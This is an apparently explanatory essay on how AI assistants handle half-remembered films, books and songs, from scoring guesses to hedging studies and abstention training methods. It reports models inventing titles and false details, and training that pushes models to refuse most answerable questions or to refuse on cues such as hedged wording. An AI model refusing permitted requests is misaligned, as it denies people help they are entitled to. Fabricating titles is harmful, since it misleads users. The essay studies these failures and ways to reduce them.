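As an illustration, suppose a correct title scores 1, a real but wrong title scores -0.1, an invented title scores -0.6, and naming no title scores 0. An invented title scores lower than a real but wrong one because a person can reject a real film by looking at its poster, but may search for an invented one for an hour.

If the assistant knows that a title is real and gives it a 30% chance of being right, the guess is worth

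0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.23

Now suppose the assistant has not looked the title up, and there is a 40% chance that it is invented. The chance of being right is still 30%, which leaves 30% for a real but wrong title:

0.3 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.03

The risk of inventing a title removes almost all the value of guessing. If the penalty for an invented title were 0.7 instead of 0.6, guessing would be slightly worse than saying nothing.

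The assistant should therefore confirm that a title exists before offering it. If it looks up every candidate like this one and drops the invented ones, its average score rises from 0.03 to 0.27. Of every 100 such candidates, 60 exist and 30 are right, so a title that passes the lookup has a 50% chance of being right, up from 30%.

A lookup will sometimes discard a correct title, because catalogues miss real works. Even if it discarded half of all real titles, the average score would be about 0.14. It would have to discard almost nine in ten of them before the assistant scored better without the lookup. That could happen with local advertisements or cassettes a band sold at its concerts, but is very unlikely with feature films.

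The same values can be used to decide how many titles to list. With a penalty of 0.1, a real title is worth offering if its chance of being right is above about 9%. If the assistant has three real films with chances of 40%, 15% and 5%, they add 0.34, 0.065 and −0.045 points, so it should offer only the first two. This assumes that the person checks every film. If they stop at the one they recognise, the third film adds 0.01, which is too little to justify the risk that they confuse its plot with the one they remember.

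All of this depends on an accurate description, since an embellished match costs far more than 0.1.

### OpenAI's rules on guessing

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The point values above follow the same order. But a ranking doesn't show how much worse one outcome is than another, so it can't settle whether to make a guess that has a 30% chance of being right. It also doesn't distinguish between naming the wrong film and inventing one.

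Two of OpenAI's examples are more helpful. When a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the assistant should assume they mean Rochester, New York, answer, and invite a correction. When a user asks for the MD5 hash (a code computed from a piece of text) of "gremlin", the assistant should say it isn't sure and recommend a tool that can compute it. OpenAI counts a made-up hash as a violation even if the assistant adds "I believe".

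The difference may be that a user can see at once that the assistant has picked the wrong Rochester, but has to compute the hash to find out that the assistant got it wrong. If so, a user can also easily tell when a real, accurately described film isn't the one they meant, but has to look up an invented title to find out that it doesn't exist.

Several other rules apply directly to half-remembered items:

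- The assistant should usually try to fill gaps from context or by searching before it asks the user.
- When it does ask, it should if possible make a first attempt at the task in the same reply.
- It should leave out a detail that is uncertain and not essential, which would have kept the peanut butter out of the *Pagemaster* answer.
- It should not just give up. OpenAI lists "This question is too hard for me" as a violation in an example about a maths problem.

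These rules come from the version of 27 October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an update on 18 August 2026 that clarified how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises" and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both changes matter for items that may not exist. The update also removed guidance that OpenAI considered outdated, so some of these rules may have changed. The rules describe intended behaviour, and models do not always follow them.

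### Whether to offer an unconfirmed title

The case for guessing freely is that the person can recognise the right answer. Someone who has been looking for a film for ten years loses very little by glancing at the poster for the wrong one. An assistant that waits until it is certain will fail to suggest many correct titles.

The case for naming only confirmed titles is that the person often can't tell a good guess from a bad one. A model can repeat the same wrong answer, a false description of the work can seem to confirm it, and an invented title can end up on a forum where another assistant finds it. Software can also enforce a ban on unconfirmed titles, whereas an instruction to "guess sensibly" relies on the model's judgement.

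Much of this disagreement comes from using "confirmed" to mean either that a work exists or that it is the one the person wants. The calculation supports requiring proof that the work exists, but not proof that it is the right one. A rule that required both would have withheld *My First Book* from the parent who was looking for it, because the description on file mentioned none of the pictures they remembered. A photograph of the cover would have let the parent decide in seconds.

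The assistant should usually withhold a title that the model produces from memory and that no catalogue lists. If the person has tried everything else and asks for any lead, it could reply, "One title comes to mind, but I found no record of it and may have made it up." Whether this is worth doing depends on how often such titles turn out to be real. A developer can estimate that by having someone investigate a sample.

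### How people read hedges

When an assistant offers a guess, the person needs to know that it is one. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied this in *I'm Not Sure, But*, an experiment in which 404 people each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. For one group, half of the AI's answers included a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…". Another group saw impersonal hedges such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems…".

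First-person hedges made people less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it. People who saw these hedges also gave more right answers than people who saw none. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, and those effects could be due to chance.

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no clue to whether a particular answer was right. The improvement probably came from people relying less on the AI and more on the other sources they were free to consult. Someone looking for a half-remembered film also has their own memory to consult.

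A later experiment, reported in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), is much closer to identifying a film. A person saw a target pattern and described the pieces to an AI, which had to pick them out of 24 similar ones. The person knew the target but couldn't see the options, much like someone describing a film they can't name. The AI often described its chosen piece vaguely, and sometimes just repeated the person's description, which gave little sign of whether it had picked the right piece. An assistant creates the same problem when it repeats a searcher's details back as a film's plot.

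The researchers showed 210 people recordings of these exchanges, most without a view of the AI's board, and asked how they would respond. With the AI's original messages, people accepted 78% of the wrong pieces and could not tell them from the right ones. When the messages instead described the chosen piece precisely and added a hedge if it was wrong, people accepted only 36% of the wrong pieces and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

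However, an assistant doesn't know which pieces are wrong, as the researchers did. When the researchers placed the hedges according to the model's uncertainty, which predicted errors only slightly better than chance, people deferred to the hedges without making better decisions. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that poorly placed hedges can do more harm than good. They also describe the 2024 experiment as showing no gain in accuracy, though Kim and colleagues reported one.

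The model's error rate rose from 19% to 50% when the set contained similar pieces, but its uncertainty hardly rose. An assistant may likewise sound as sure about a film with three remakes as about one with none.

A precise description, such as "Wayne Crawford plays the hero, not Bill Pullman", is safer to rely on than a hedge, because it does not require the assistant to know when it is wrong. It also gives the person something to check. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) notes that the meaning of hedges such as "I think" and "probably" depends heavily on context, and that models' hedges often don't match their internal confidence. Assistants still shouldn't remove hedges altogether, since confident wording raises trust even in wrong answers, according to earlier research that *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) summarises.

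Guidance conflicts on whether assistants should state their confidence as a percentage. OpenAI tells its models to avoid percentages unless someone asks, while Microsoft's design advice page *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* includes "I am 60% confident that…" among its examples. An assistant should give a percentage only if its developer has checked on test requests that it is accurate, so that titles given with 60% confidence, for example, are right about 60% of the time. Microsoft also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and recommends testing them with a system's actual users.

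### Three replies to one request

The right reply to the request about the kidnapped girl, the paperback heroes and Bill Pullman depends on what the search finds. Suppose it finds a plot summary of *Jake Speed*:

| Sentence | Purpose |
|---|---|
| "This looks like *Jake Speed*, from 1986." | Names one title and gives the year, so that the person can look it up. "Looks like" leaves the decision to them. |
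| "In the summary I found, a paperback hero and his author help a woman save her sister." | Gives the rare detail that makes the match strong, as an outside source describes it. |
| "It's older than you thought, and Wayne Crawford plays the hero, not Bill Pullman." | States what doesn't fit, so that the person doesn't reject the film on seeing the cast list. |
| "I couldn't confirm the part about the grandfather's letters." | Leaves an unknown detail unknown instead of adding it to the plot. |
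| "Does the trailer look familiar?" | Asks the person to check the film against their memory. |

If the assistant thinks of *Jake Speed* but finds only a database entry without a plot, it should make a weaker claim:

| Sentence | Purpose |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, but it could be *Jake Speed*, from 1986." | Uses a first-person hedge. The assistant can offer the guess because it knows that the film exists. |
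| "A film database lists it, but I found no plot summary, so I can't tell whether it has the paperback heroes." | Separates what the assistant has confirmed from what it hasn't, and names the detail that would decide the matter. |
| "Wayne Crawford stars in it, not Bill Pullman." | Reports the known mismatch even though it makes the guess look worse. |
| "Where did you see the film?" | Asks one open question that could change where to search, without suggesting a detail. |

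If no candidate is good enough to offer, the assistant can still give the person something to use:

| Sentence | Purpose |
|---|---|
| "I couldn't find this film." | Reports the result of the search and claims nothing about whether the film exists. |
| "I searched a film database and the web for the plot, with and without Bill Pullman and the 1990s." | Shows which searches the person needn't repeat. It must be true. |
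| "Most films in the database have no detailed plot, so it could be listed there without my finding it." | Explains why the failure is weak evidence. |
| "You could post your description on r/tipofmytongue, where someone may recognise the paperback heroes." | Suggests where to ask next and which detail to stress. |

This last reply is longer than "I don't know", but a short reason makes an occasional refusal easier to accept. Nahar and colleagues also cite research by Wester and others in which people found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than more informative replies. Nothing in the description matches a known false memory, so the reply doesn't suggest that the film may not exist.

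### Raising doubt about a memory

A request for the 1990s film in which Sinbad plays a genie is different, because the assistant has specific reasons for doubt. It could reply:

> I found no record of a film with Sinbad as a genie, and he has said he never made one, though many people remember it. *Kazaam*, from 1996, has a similar-looking poster, but Shaquille O'Neal plays the genie. Could that be the film you remember? If not, you could check television listings from the year you saw it.

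The reply questions only one detail of the memory, the actor. It mentions that many people share the memory, which makes the mistake seem ordinary, but it doesn't treat their number as evidence. It asks about the likely source of the confusion instead of asserting it, so the person can disagree without having to defend their memory. The suggestion to check the listings is more than a polite way to end the conversation, because they could settle the matter either way.

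Most cases of two films merging in memory are not well known. If one film has the remembered plot and another has the remembered star, the assistant can name both and ask, "Could you have seen both of these?" It should do this only when it has found two real films that fit, because the suggestion could become part of what the person remembers.

Many believers in *Shazaam* will answer that it was definitely not *Kazaam*. The assistant should then neither argue nor suddenly agree that the film exists. In OpenAI's example, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the assistant replies that the scientific consensus is that it isn't, and that it isn't there to persuade them. OpenAI also rules out changing a factual answer just because a user has taken a side. But the evidence against an unknown film is far weaker than the evidence against a flat Earth, so the assistant should be much more willing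 to change its mind. It can search again without *Kazaam*, and it should take a photograph of a video box seriously but remember that people have faked evidence of this film before.

### Denying that a real item exists

An assistant that is careful about invented titles can make the opposite mistake and tell someone that a real item doesn't exist. People nearly made the same mistake when they suspected that two real songs, "Ready 'n' Steady" and "Everyone Knows That", were fakes.

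Wrongly telling someone that a work doesn't exist is harder to correct than suggesting the wrong one. A person can reject a wrong film by looking at it, but they can disprove a denial only by finding the work, and the denial gives them a reason to stop looking. It may also lead them to distrust an accurate memory.

Suppose a correct denial earns 0.3 points, because it saves the person further searching, and a wrongful one loses 0.6. Denial then beats "I could not find it" only if the chance that the item never existed is above two thirds. If 5% of requests are for items that never existed, and a search finds 90% of real ones, that chance is only 34% after a failed search, so a denial would be wrong about twice as often as right.

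A denial can also be literally true and still mislead. If an assistant had told the Goodreads user who remembered "something like SOCIAL GRACES" that no novel of that name features a necklace that belonged to Marie Antoinette, the user might have stopped looking for the book, *Social Crimes*. A better reply would be, "I found no novel called *Social Graces* with that plot, but the title may be slightly different." Recent releases need the same care because they may be missing from a model's training data.

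Tests that count refusals can hide this error. The cautious assistant B in the scoring example declined on 22 findable items, and would have scored the same whether it replied "I could not find it" or "No such film exists". Testers should count the two kinds of reply separately and penalise the denials, which would all be false.

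## Training a model to decline when nothing fits

A developer can train a model to reply "I could not find it" by giving it examples of that reply, or by rewarding the reply when no title fits. Both methods can backfire if the developer doesn't account for which questions the model can already answer. No published study seems to have tested either method on half-remembered books, films or songs. The evidence comes from trivia, general knowledge and maths questions, mostly with small open models.

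### How training on unknown titles can teach a model to invent

A developer could fine-tune a model, which means training it further on example requests and replies, using solved forum requests paired with their correct titles. If the model has already learned about a film, the example helps it get from a vague description to the title. If it hasn't, it has no basis for connecting the description to that particular title, so it mostly learns to answer vague descriptions with confident titles.

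*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) tested the effect of fine-tuning on factual questions by varying the share of examples that contained facts new to the model. Models learned those examples much more slowly than the rest, and their tendency to give false answers rose in proportion as they learned them. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) interprets the effect as forgetting, which it measures with facts that the model already knew well and did not see during fine-tuning. If that is right, fine-tuning on obscure films could make a model worse at naming famous ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes research in which newly learned answers also became more likely in unrelated contexts, so a model could wrongly give an obscure title as the match for other descriptions.

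Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, showed how much the choice of examples matters. They had Llama 2 7B answer each trivia question 12 times to find out which were unfamiliar, then fine-tuned three copies. The first was trained on the right answer to every question. The second was trained on "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions and the right answer for the rest. The third was trained on as many "I don't know" replies as the second, but they were not matched to what the model knew.

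As new questions became less familiar, the copy trained only on right answers gave more wrong answers, while the copy trained with matched refusals said "I don't know" more often instead. The copy trained with unmatched refusals declined about equally often whether or not a question was familiar, so its refusals would not help someone looking for a film.

### Labelling requests for one particular model

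To match the examples to the model, the developer first has to find out which titles the model can name. Suppose the developer has 10,000 solved requests. The model answers each one 20 times, with random sampling on and the same prompt and search tools it will have when deployed. A program then counts how often the right title appears.

Studies differ widely in how they decide whether a model knows an answer. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) mainly used a single answer per question, so a title the model gets right 30% of the time would be counted as unknown 70% of the time. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) took 256 answers and counted a question as unknown only if all of them were wrong. A film the model names correctly 1% of the time would still be counted as known 92% of the time, although nearly every reply the model gave a user would be wrong.

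Comparing the success rate with the confidence threshold implied by the penalty for a wrong title makes more sense. If a wrong title loses a quarter of a point, the threshold is 20%. A request with 9 right answers out of 20 should get a title, and a request with only 1 should get a refusal. With 20 answers, the standard error at that threshold is about 9 percentage points, so requests with two to six right answers need more sampling.

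These labels are valid only for one model with one set of sources. Labels made for a larger model would train a smaller one to name titles it hasn't learned, while a stronger model trained on a weaker one's labels would learn to decline when it could have helped. The developer has to repeat the sampling for each new model and after any large change to the search tools.

The training set also needs absent items, which the developer can make in the same ways as for a test. A made-up film can keep its label for the next model, but the developer needs to check again any real film whose record they removed.

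Each request then needs a target reply that claims no more than the evidence supports:

| Result of sampling and search | Target reply |
|---|---|
| The model usually finds the title, and a record confirms a rare detail | Names the title, gives that detail and says what doesn't fit |
| The success rate is just above the threshold, or the record has no plot | Offers the title as a guess and says what is unconfirmed |
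| The success rate is below the threshold | Says that it found no match and lists the searches it ran |
| The item is absent | Says the same, and raises doubt about the item only if the search results give a specific reason |

Even a reply with the right title can teach a model to embellish if it includes a plot detail the model doesn't know. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by splitting each training reply into separate claims and checking the factual ones. A second model wrote five questions about each factual claim, and the model in training answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions drew a supporting answer and no more than two drew a contradicting one. The second model then rewrote the reply without the unknown claims.

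They tested the result by asking Qwen3 4B for 500 short biographies. The evidence supported 36% of its claims after ordinary fine-tuning and 56% after training on the rewritten replies. But the rewritten replies also led the model to refuse 252 requests, up from 4, and the number of supported claims fell by half. Training the model on its own unchecked replies, which takes less work, didn't raise the share of supported claims (34%).

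Becker and colleagues did not require the model to know claims that were already in the prompt. A developer can use this by putting the film's record in the training prompt and writing the target reply from it. The model then practises reporting what is in the record instead of recalling the plot from memory.

### R-Tuning

R-Tuning, from 2023, was an early method for training models on known and unknown questions. Zhang and colleagues had a model answer every training question once, then labeled the questions it got right as known and the rest as unknown. After each question's correct answer, they added a prompt asking whether the model was sure, followed by "I am sure" for known questions and "I am unsure" for unknown ones. They then fine-tuned the model on both sets. The fine-tuned model answers first and then states whether it is sure.

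Zhang and colleagues tested models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on three sets of unanswerable questions, some about made-up concepts, and found that the models declined 87% to 99% of the time. After ordinary fine-tuning, the same models declined 1% to 35% of the time, even though the prompt allowed them to refuse.

The results on answerable questions are much worse. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that R-Tuning cut Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers to general-knowledge questions from 55% to 18%, but also cut its right answers from 39% to 25%. On multiple-choice science questions, right answers fell from 82% to 10% because the model declined 88% of the questions. Wei and colleagues found the same problem in school maths. Their model had solved 83% of the problems before R-Tuning, and afterwards it declined 91% of them. Both teams trained on general-knowledge questions, so the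 models had learned to refuse well beyond the kind of question used in training.

These teams replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", whereas the main version of R-Tuning kept the right answer and added "I am unsure", so it might have refused less often. But keeping the answer still trains the model on facts it doesn't know. For half-remembered films, a developer should leave unknown titles out of the training answers and find another way to keep the model from declining too often.

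### Scoring right, declined and wrong answers differently

Reinforcement learning gives that control. The model writes several replies to the same request instead of copying a target reply, and a program scores them. Training then makes replies with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. Most recent work uses a version of this called GRPO.

Wei and colleagues gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Suppose a model gives eight replies to a film request: one right title, five wrong ones and two refusals. The average score is (1 − 5)/8 = −0.5. A refusal scores 0, which is above average, so training makes refusals more likely. If five titles had been right and one wrong, the average would be 0.5 and training would make refusals less likely. If refusals score the same as wrong titles, as they do on most benchmarks, they can never score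 above average.

With Wei's scores, refusals gain whenever wrong titles outnumber right ones, so the method trains the model towards a confidence threshold of 50%. If a wrong title costs λ points, refusals gain when

λ × wrong titles > right titles

which gives the same threshold, λ / (1 + λ), as the scoring rule for tests. A developer can also move the threshold by changing the score for declining. Wei and colleagues tried three values with Llama 3.1 8B on questions with search results supplied:

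| Score for declining | Threshold it implies | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

All three versions gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the model did before training, when it got 48.8% right and 43.5% wrong. On hard questions that almost no method could answer, the version with a score of 0 declined 84.5% of the time and otherwise answered wrongly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that the reward for declining controls this trade-off, and that moderate rewards reduce wrong answers without severely reducing right ones, particularly in larger models.

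Gao and colleagues warn that fixed scores can teach a model to refuse everything. Early in training, most of the groups that contain a refusal contain only refusals and wrong answers, so training nearly always reinforces the refusals. In one of their runs, the model soon declined every question, and it stopped learning because all its replies had the same score. This isn't inevitable. Wei and colleagues used the same scores with Llama, and its accuracy fell by only about one point on average across four tests without search.

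KARL, the method Gao and colleagues propose, uses the model's group of replies to each question during training to check whether it can answer. If any reply is right, a refusal loses a point, as a wrong answer does. If none is right, a refusal gains a point. At first, only right answers earn credit on half the training questions, so that the model doesn't start refusing too early. On the general-knowledge questions, KARL took Llama 3.1 8B from 39% right and 55% wrong to 43% right and 17% wrong. With fixed scores, the model got 35% right and 12% wrong.

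KARL relabels each question as the model changes, so its labels don't go out of date. But it is too lenient on guesses for an assistant that should avoid wrong titles. If a model has a 10% chance of naming the right film, a group of eight replies will include the right title 57% of the time, and in all those groups KARL penalizes a refusal as heavily as a wrong title.

Gao and colleagues also tried rewarding only right answers throughout the first stage. The model stopped declining to answer and never started again, because reinforcement learning can only reward replies that the model sometimes gives. A developer whose model never says "I could not find it" should therefore begin with some supervised examples of that reply.

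### Abstain-R1

The questions in the experiments above all had answers. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a model on questions that can't be answered from the information given, such as a maths problem that never defines one of its variables. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B on about 4,600 examples written by a larger model. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on a mix of questions, about 30% of which were unanswerable.

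On an answerable question, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and a refusal −1. On an unanswerable one, a refusal earned 0.3 points, plus 0.7 if the model correctly explained what was missing. Every reply could also earn a point for its format. The table compares the result with simpler versions:

| Version | Answerable: right | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined with the right reason |
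|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Five examples in the prompt, no training | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| Supervised training only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| No penalty for wrongly declining | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| No unanswerable questions in training | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |

Without the penalty for wrongly declining, the model declined more than a third of the questions it should have answered. Learning to decline also limited its improvement on answerable questions. Accuracy on them rose from 48.8% to 57.2%, about ten points short of the 67.5% reached by the same training without unanswerable questions. Liang and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the rise to 57.2% that the gains don't come at the expense of answerable questions. The gains were smaller on a separate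 benchmark, where refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 30% to 40%.

Using these scores for half-remembered items would be a mistake, because they rank a refusal below a wrong answer whenever an answer exists. That is reasonable for a maths problem that contains everything needed to solve it. But a model may be unable to name a film that does exist, and then a refusal is better than a wrong title.

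A developer could instead start from the point values for choosing a reply, which give "I could not find it" a score of 0 and subtract points for wrong titles and false denials. The reward for a correct explanation is worth keeping in a different form, in which a program compares the searches the reply mentions with a log of the searches the assistant ran.

### Changing refusals with a single example

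In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) changed how often a model declines by training it on one maths problem. The problem asks for the price of a 36-minute payphone call but leaves out the rate for the first minutes. The method uses two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. The teacher never changes, and it sees the problem with a short instruction to answer if the information is sufficient and abstain if it isn't. The student sees only the problem.

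The student writes 32 attempts. After each piece of text, a program compares the probabilities that the two copies give to every possible next piece, v:

difference = Σ s(v) log(s(v) / t(v))

where s(v) is the student's probability and t(v) is the teacher's. The difference is large where the student is likely to write something that the teacher would not, such as an assumed price. Training reduces the average difference, and ten rounds of this complete the process. Nobody tells the model the answer or even that the problem has none. For Qwen3 4B, the results across seven sets of questions were:

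| Version | Answerable: right | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90.6% | 47.0% |
| Instruction in the prompt, no training | 90.3% | 74.8% |
| Trained on 1,120 problems | 90.0% | 76.7% |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 87.1% | 86.1% |
| Trained on the payphone problem with the rate restored | 90.3% | 45.8% |

The last row shows that the missing rate produced the change, since the same problem with the rate included had no such effect. The result also depended on model size. The 8-billion-parameter version improved about as much as this one, but the 1.7-billion-parameter version declined fewer unanswerable questions after training (64%) than it did with the instruction in its prompt (70%).

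One example was enough because the model could already detect the problem and only had to be trained to act on it. Before training, it noted that something was missing in nearly four out of five unanswerable cases, but answered anyway in 43% of those. After training, it did so in 4.5%.

A model may not notice anything wrong with a request for a film that nobody made. Li and Gu say that when neither the model nor its prompted copy detects uncertainty, a developer will still need a stronger teacher or a search. They also found that longer training made models decline more hard science questions that do have answers. The risk could be greater with film requests, since most leave out a great deal and a model might treat them all like the payphone problem.

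### When the wrong cue triggers a refusal

Models sometimes decline simply because they are given the option. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three commercial models true-or-false logic questions, then repeated them with "Unknown" as an extra option. The models chose it 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" had almost the same effect. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

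When the researchers removed the "Unknown" option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the questions they had declined. Ling and colleagues conclude that the refusals came from bias, not inability, but guessing alone would get 50% right. If the models knew some answers and guessed the others, they knew only about a third. Similarly, the models' written reasoning had reached the right answer in 41% of these cases before they chose "Unknown".

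The effect nearly disappeared on ordinary multiple-choice questions, so it may not occur when a model is free to name any film. Still, a prompt with the line "reply NO MATCH if nothing fits" gives the model a similar way to decline. A developer can test requests for titles that can be found, with and without that line, and count how many titles the model stops naming when the line is included.

Training on user ratings discourages a model from declining, since people in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues preferred false answers to refusals. It would be safer to ask people whether the film was the right one after they have had a chance to watch a clip.

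Another model can do the scoring instead, but it can misjudge replies about unfamiliar subjects. Kang and colleagues found that overrating such replies does more harm than underrating them. They trained scoring models to avoid overrating, and models trained on those scores wrote more factual book and film plots. A scoring model used to train an assistant should be given the film's record and give no credit for scenes that the record doesn't support.

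Vague wording is probably the most dangerous cue for a model to learn in this task. If the training requests with a match are clear and those without one are vague, a model can score well by declining whenever it sees "I think" or "maybe". Real requests often contain such phrases, even when the assistant could easily find the film.

### Matched pairs of vague requests

One way to prevent this is to train on pairs of equally vague requests, where the assistant can find the item for one but not the other. No published study seems to have tried this with half-remembered items, but related ideas have worked elsewhere. The maths questions used for Abstain-R1 come in answerable and unanswerable pairs, and the payphone problem had an answerable counterpart.

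For an assistant that searches, the two requests in a pair can be identical, with only the search results changed. The developer can then vary the wording separately. With the request that seems to describe *Jake Speed*, this gives four examples:

| Wording | Film's record | Target reply |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with "think this was" and "I thought it was" | In the collection | Names *Jake Speed* as a likely match |
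| Original | Removed | Says that it found no match |
| Same details without the hedges | In the collection | Names *Jake Speed* as a likely match |
| Same details without the hedges | Removed | Says that it found no match |

Hedged wording now appears equally often with both replies, so only the search results can help the model decide whether to decline. All four examples keep the wrong decade and the wrong actor, which should also teach the model that a false memory is no reason to give up. The precautions for removing an item from a test also apply here, so these examples suit only models that can't name *Jake Speed* without searching.

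Training a model without search requires a different kind of pair. The developer can pair a request the model usually solves with one it almost never solves, choosing two of similar length with similar numbers of hedges and concrete details.

To check whether the matching worked, the developer can train a small classifier to predict from the wording alone which requests should get a refusal. If it is right much more than half the time on new pairs, the wording still reveals which requests to decline. The developer should also count a pair as correct only when the trained assistant handles both requests correctly. An assistant that always declines or always names a title gets one request right in each pair, so it would score zero.

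Half of these examples end in a refusal, probably a far higher share than in real use, so the model may learn to decline too often. Adding ordinary requests for findable works to the later stages of training should reduce this. The developer can then set the final balance between answering and declining using a test with a realistic mix of requests.

### Training, a system prompt or a separate checker

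A system prompt, a standing instruction from the developer, is the easiest option because it needs no training data and adds only a few words to each request. Li and Gu's two-sentence instruction raised Qwen3 4B's refusals of unanswerable questions from 47% to 75%, with almost no loss of correct answers.

The effect of prompting varies a lot. Liang and colleagues found that putting five examples in the prompt greatly increased refusals in their 3-billion-parameter model but not in the 7-billion-parameter version. In *Twin Worlds*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a prompt that encourages GPT-5.1 to abstain. It hardly changed the results on questions that combine facts from several documents, but on fact-checking questions it raised refusals from 32% to 84% and lowered accuracy from 63% to 40%.

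A separate checker can decide whether to release a model's answer without changing the model. The Twin Worlds method makes three versions of a question and its evidence, replacing the names with made-up ones, and has the model answer each version. An answer that comes from the evidence should change to match the new names. If it doesn't in at least two of the three versions, the checker withholds the original answer. With GPT-5.1, this raised refusals from 5% to 70% on questions whose evidence didn't support an answer, while accuracy on the multi-document questions stayed at about 94%. For a film request, such a checker could show whether a title came from the search results, but it would also reject a correct title that the model had only remembered.

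*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that reads a model's internal numbers while the model reasons, and steps in when they suggest that a maths problem has no answer. In an 8-billion-parameter model, refusals of unanswerable problems rose from 17% to 61%, while accuracy on answerable ones fell by only one percentage point. The checker needs access to the model's internals and was trained on 2,000 pairs of problems.

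Training takes more computation at the start than a separate checker does, but less for each request afterwards. Labelling 10,000 requests by generating 20 answers to each takes 200,000 replies. A checker that needs three extra replies per request would reach that total after about 67,000 requests. This comparison leaves out the computation for the training itself, and the developer has to produce new labels whenever the model changes.

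*EARS* (Xie, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from a shopping platform's assistant. The team trained the assistant's models to decline requests they couldn't handle and to give a reason, such as missing information. Several AI judges labelled real requests, and the team kept a refusal label only if all the judges agreed. In a test against human labels, about 96% of the refusal labels that four judges agreed on were correct, compared with about 90% for the cheapest single judge, but using four judges cost 20 times as much. The assistant's share of acceptable replies rose from 68.5% to 78.9%. Only 8% of the training examples were refusals, so a developer may not need many.

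A developer should try a prompt first and train the model only if tests show that the prompted model still names too many wrong titles or declines too often. Neither method replaces looking up each title, since even the best version of Qwen3 4B in Li and Gu's test failed to decline 14% of the unanswerable questions.
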